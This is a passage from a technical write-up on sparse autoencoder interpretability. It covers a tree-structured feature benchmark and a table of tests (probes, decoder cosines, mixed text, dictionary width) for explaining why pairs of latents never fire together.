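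Because siblings exclude each other at every level, at most one branch of a tree is active at a time. Each tree has 85 features and 3,342 pairs in which neither feature is an ancestor of the other, so about 428,000 pairs of features in the benchmark, or 0.3% of all its pairs, can never occur together.

The benchmark covered five kinds of autoencoder, each trained with 4,096 latents, and each latent was matched to the feature with the closest direction. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best average F1 score, about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data poorly and had many nearly dead latents when few latents fired per input. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. This supports using a probe rather than a latent as the reference for whether a concept is present.

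These scores are averages over all latents, including those for features outside the trees, so they do not show how well autoencoders recover exclusive siblings. The benchmark varies the strength of correlations, the firing rates, the spread of feature strengths and the depth of the trees, but none of its comparisons turns exclusion off. Exclusion always occurs with hierarchy, so either could cause a low score. Since the dictionary has a quarter as many latents as there are features, most siblings cannot have a latent of their own.

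The software lets users switch exclusion on separately for each parent, so a direct experiment would be simple. Half the parents could have exclusive children and half could have children that may occur together, with the same firing rates in both halves. Comparing F1 scores between the halves would isolate the effect of exclusion. Researchers could also take every exclusive pair of latents in the trained dictionary and check whether the matching features are truly exclusive, nested or merely rare. This would give an error rate for each test, but it would not measure how well the tests handle related values such as French and German, because the benchmark's feature directions are nearly random and siblings have no shared component.

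### Which outcomes point to which cause

The table combines the expected outcomes. "Probe" means a probe for one latent's concept, applied where only the other latent fires.

| Cause of the exclusion | Probe | Decoder cosine | Different text | Different dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives (French and German) | Low both ways, or halfway if they share a part | About 0, or positive if they share a part | Overlap stays low even in mixed text | Both latents persist across most widths |
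| Text that rarely combines the concepts (foreign words and "as/like") | Low both ways | About 0 | Overlap rises to the chance rate or above | Both latents persist |
| Absorption ("starts with S" and "short") | Full score one way, low the other | 0.71 at equal strength, far less for a strong child | Overlap stays near zero | General latent covers the child's tokens in a narrower or Matryoshka dictionary |
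| Splitting (base64 digits and letters) | Low or halfway both ways, with a full score on both for the broader concept | 0.5 to nearly 1 | Overlap stays near zero | One latent covers both in a narrower dictionary |
| One quantity cut in two (the entropy pair) | Below the level where neither latent fires | Near −1 | Overlap stays at zero | One latent if values can be negative |
| Two unrelated features on one axis | Below the level where neither latent fires | Near −1, with both latents rare | Overlap stays near zero even where the text contains both concepts | One latent if values can be negative |

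The probe is the best first test, because it is the only one that identifies absorption directly and it needs no new autoencoder. Testing on mixed text comes next, since it can rule out an accident of the corpus. The cosine between the latents' directions takes almost no compute, but it is decisive only near −1. Training new dictionaries takes a lot of compute and is worth doing mainly when a pair might result from feature splitting.

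Real alternatives are still hard to tell apart from splits, because alternatives such as French and German are also special cases of something broader. If the tests can't rule out either explanation, only the intervention described earlier, raising both values at once, can show whether the model treats them as alternatives.

The evidence behind the table is uneven. Chanin and colleagues tested the probe method on first letters in hundreds of autoencoders and confirmed cases by changing the model's activations. Dorrell's corpus result comes from one autoencoder on GPT-2 small. Several groups have observed general latents losing their special cases as dictionaries grow, and Matryoshka training reduces absorption in most of the comparisons so far. The ideal cosines follow from simple algebra, but nobody has shown that they classify real pairs correctly. The overall procedure, the order of the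 tests and the predicted outcomes for the French and German, base64 and entropy pairs are a synthesis of these results.
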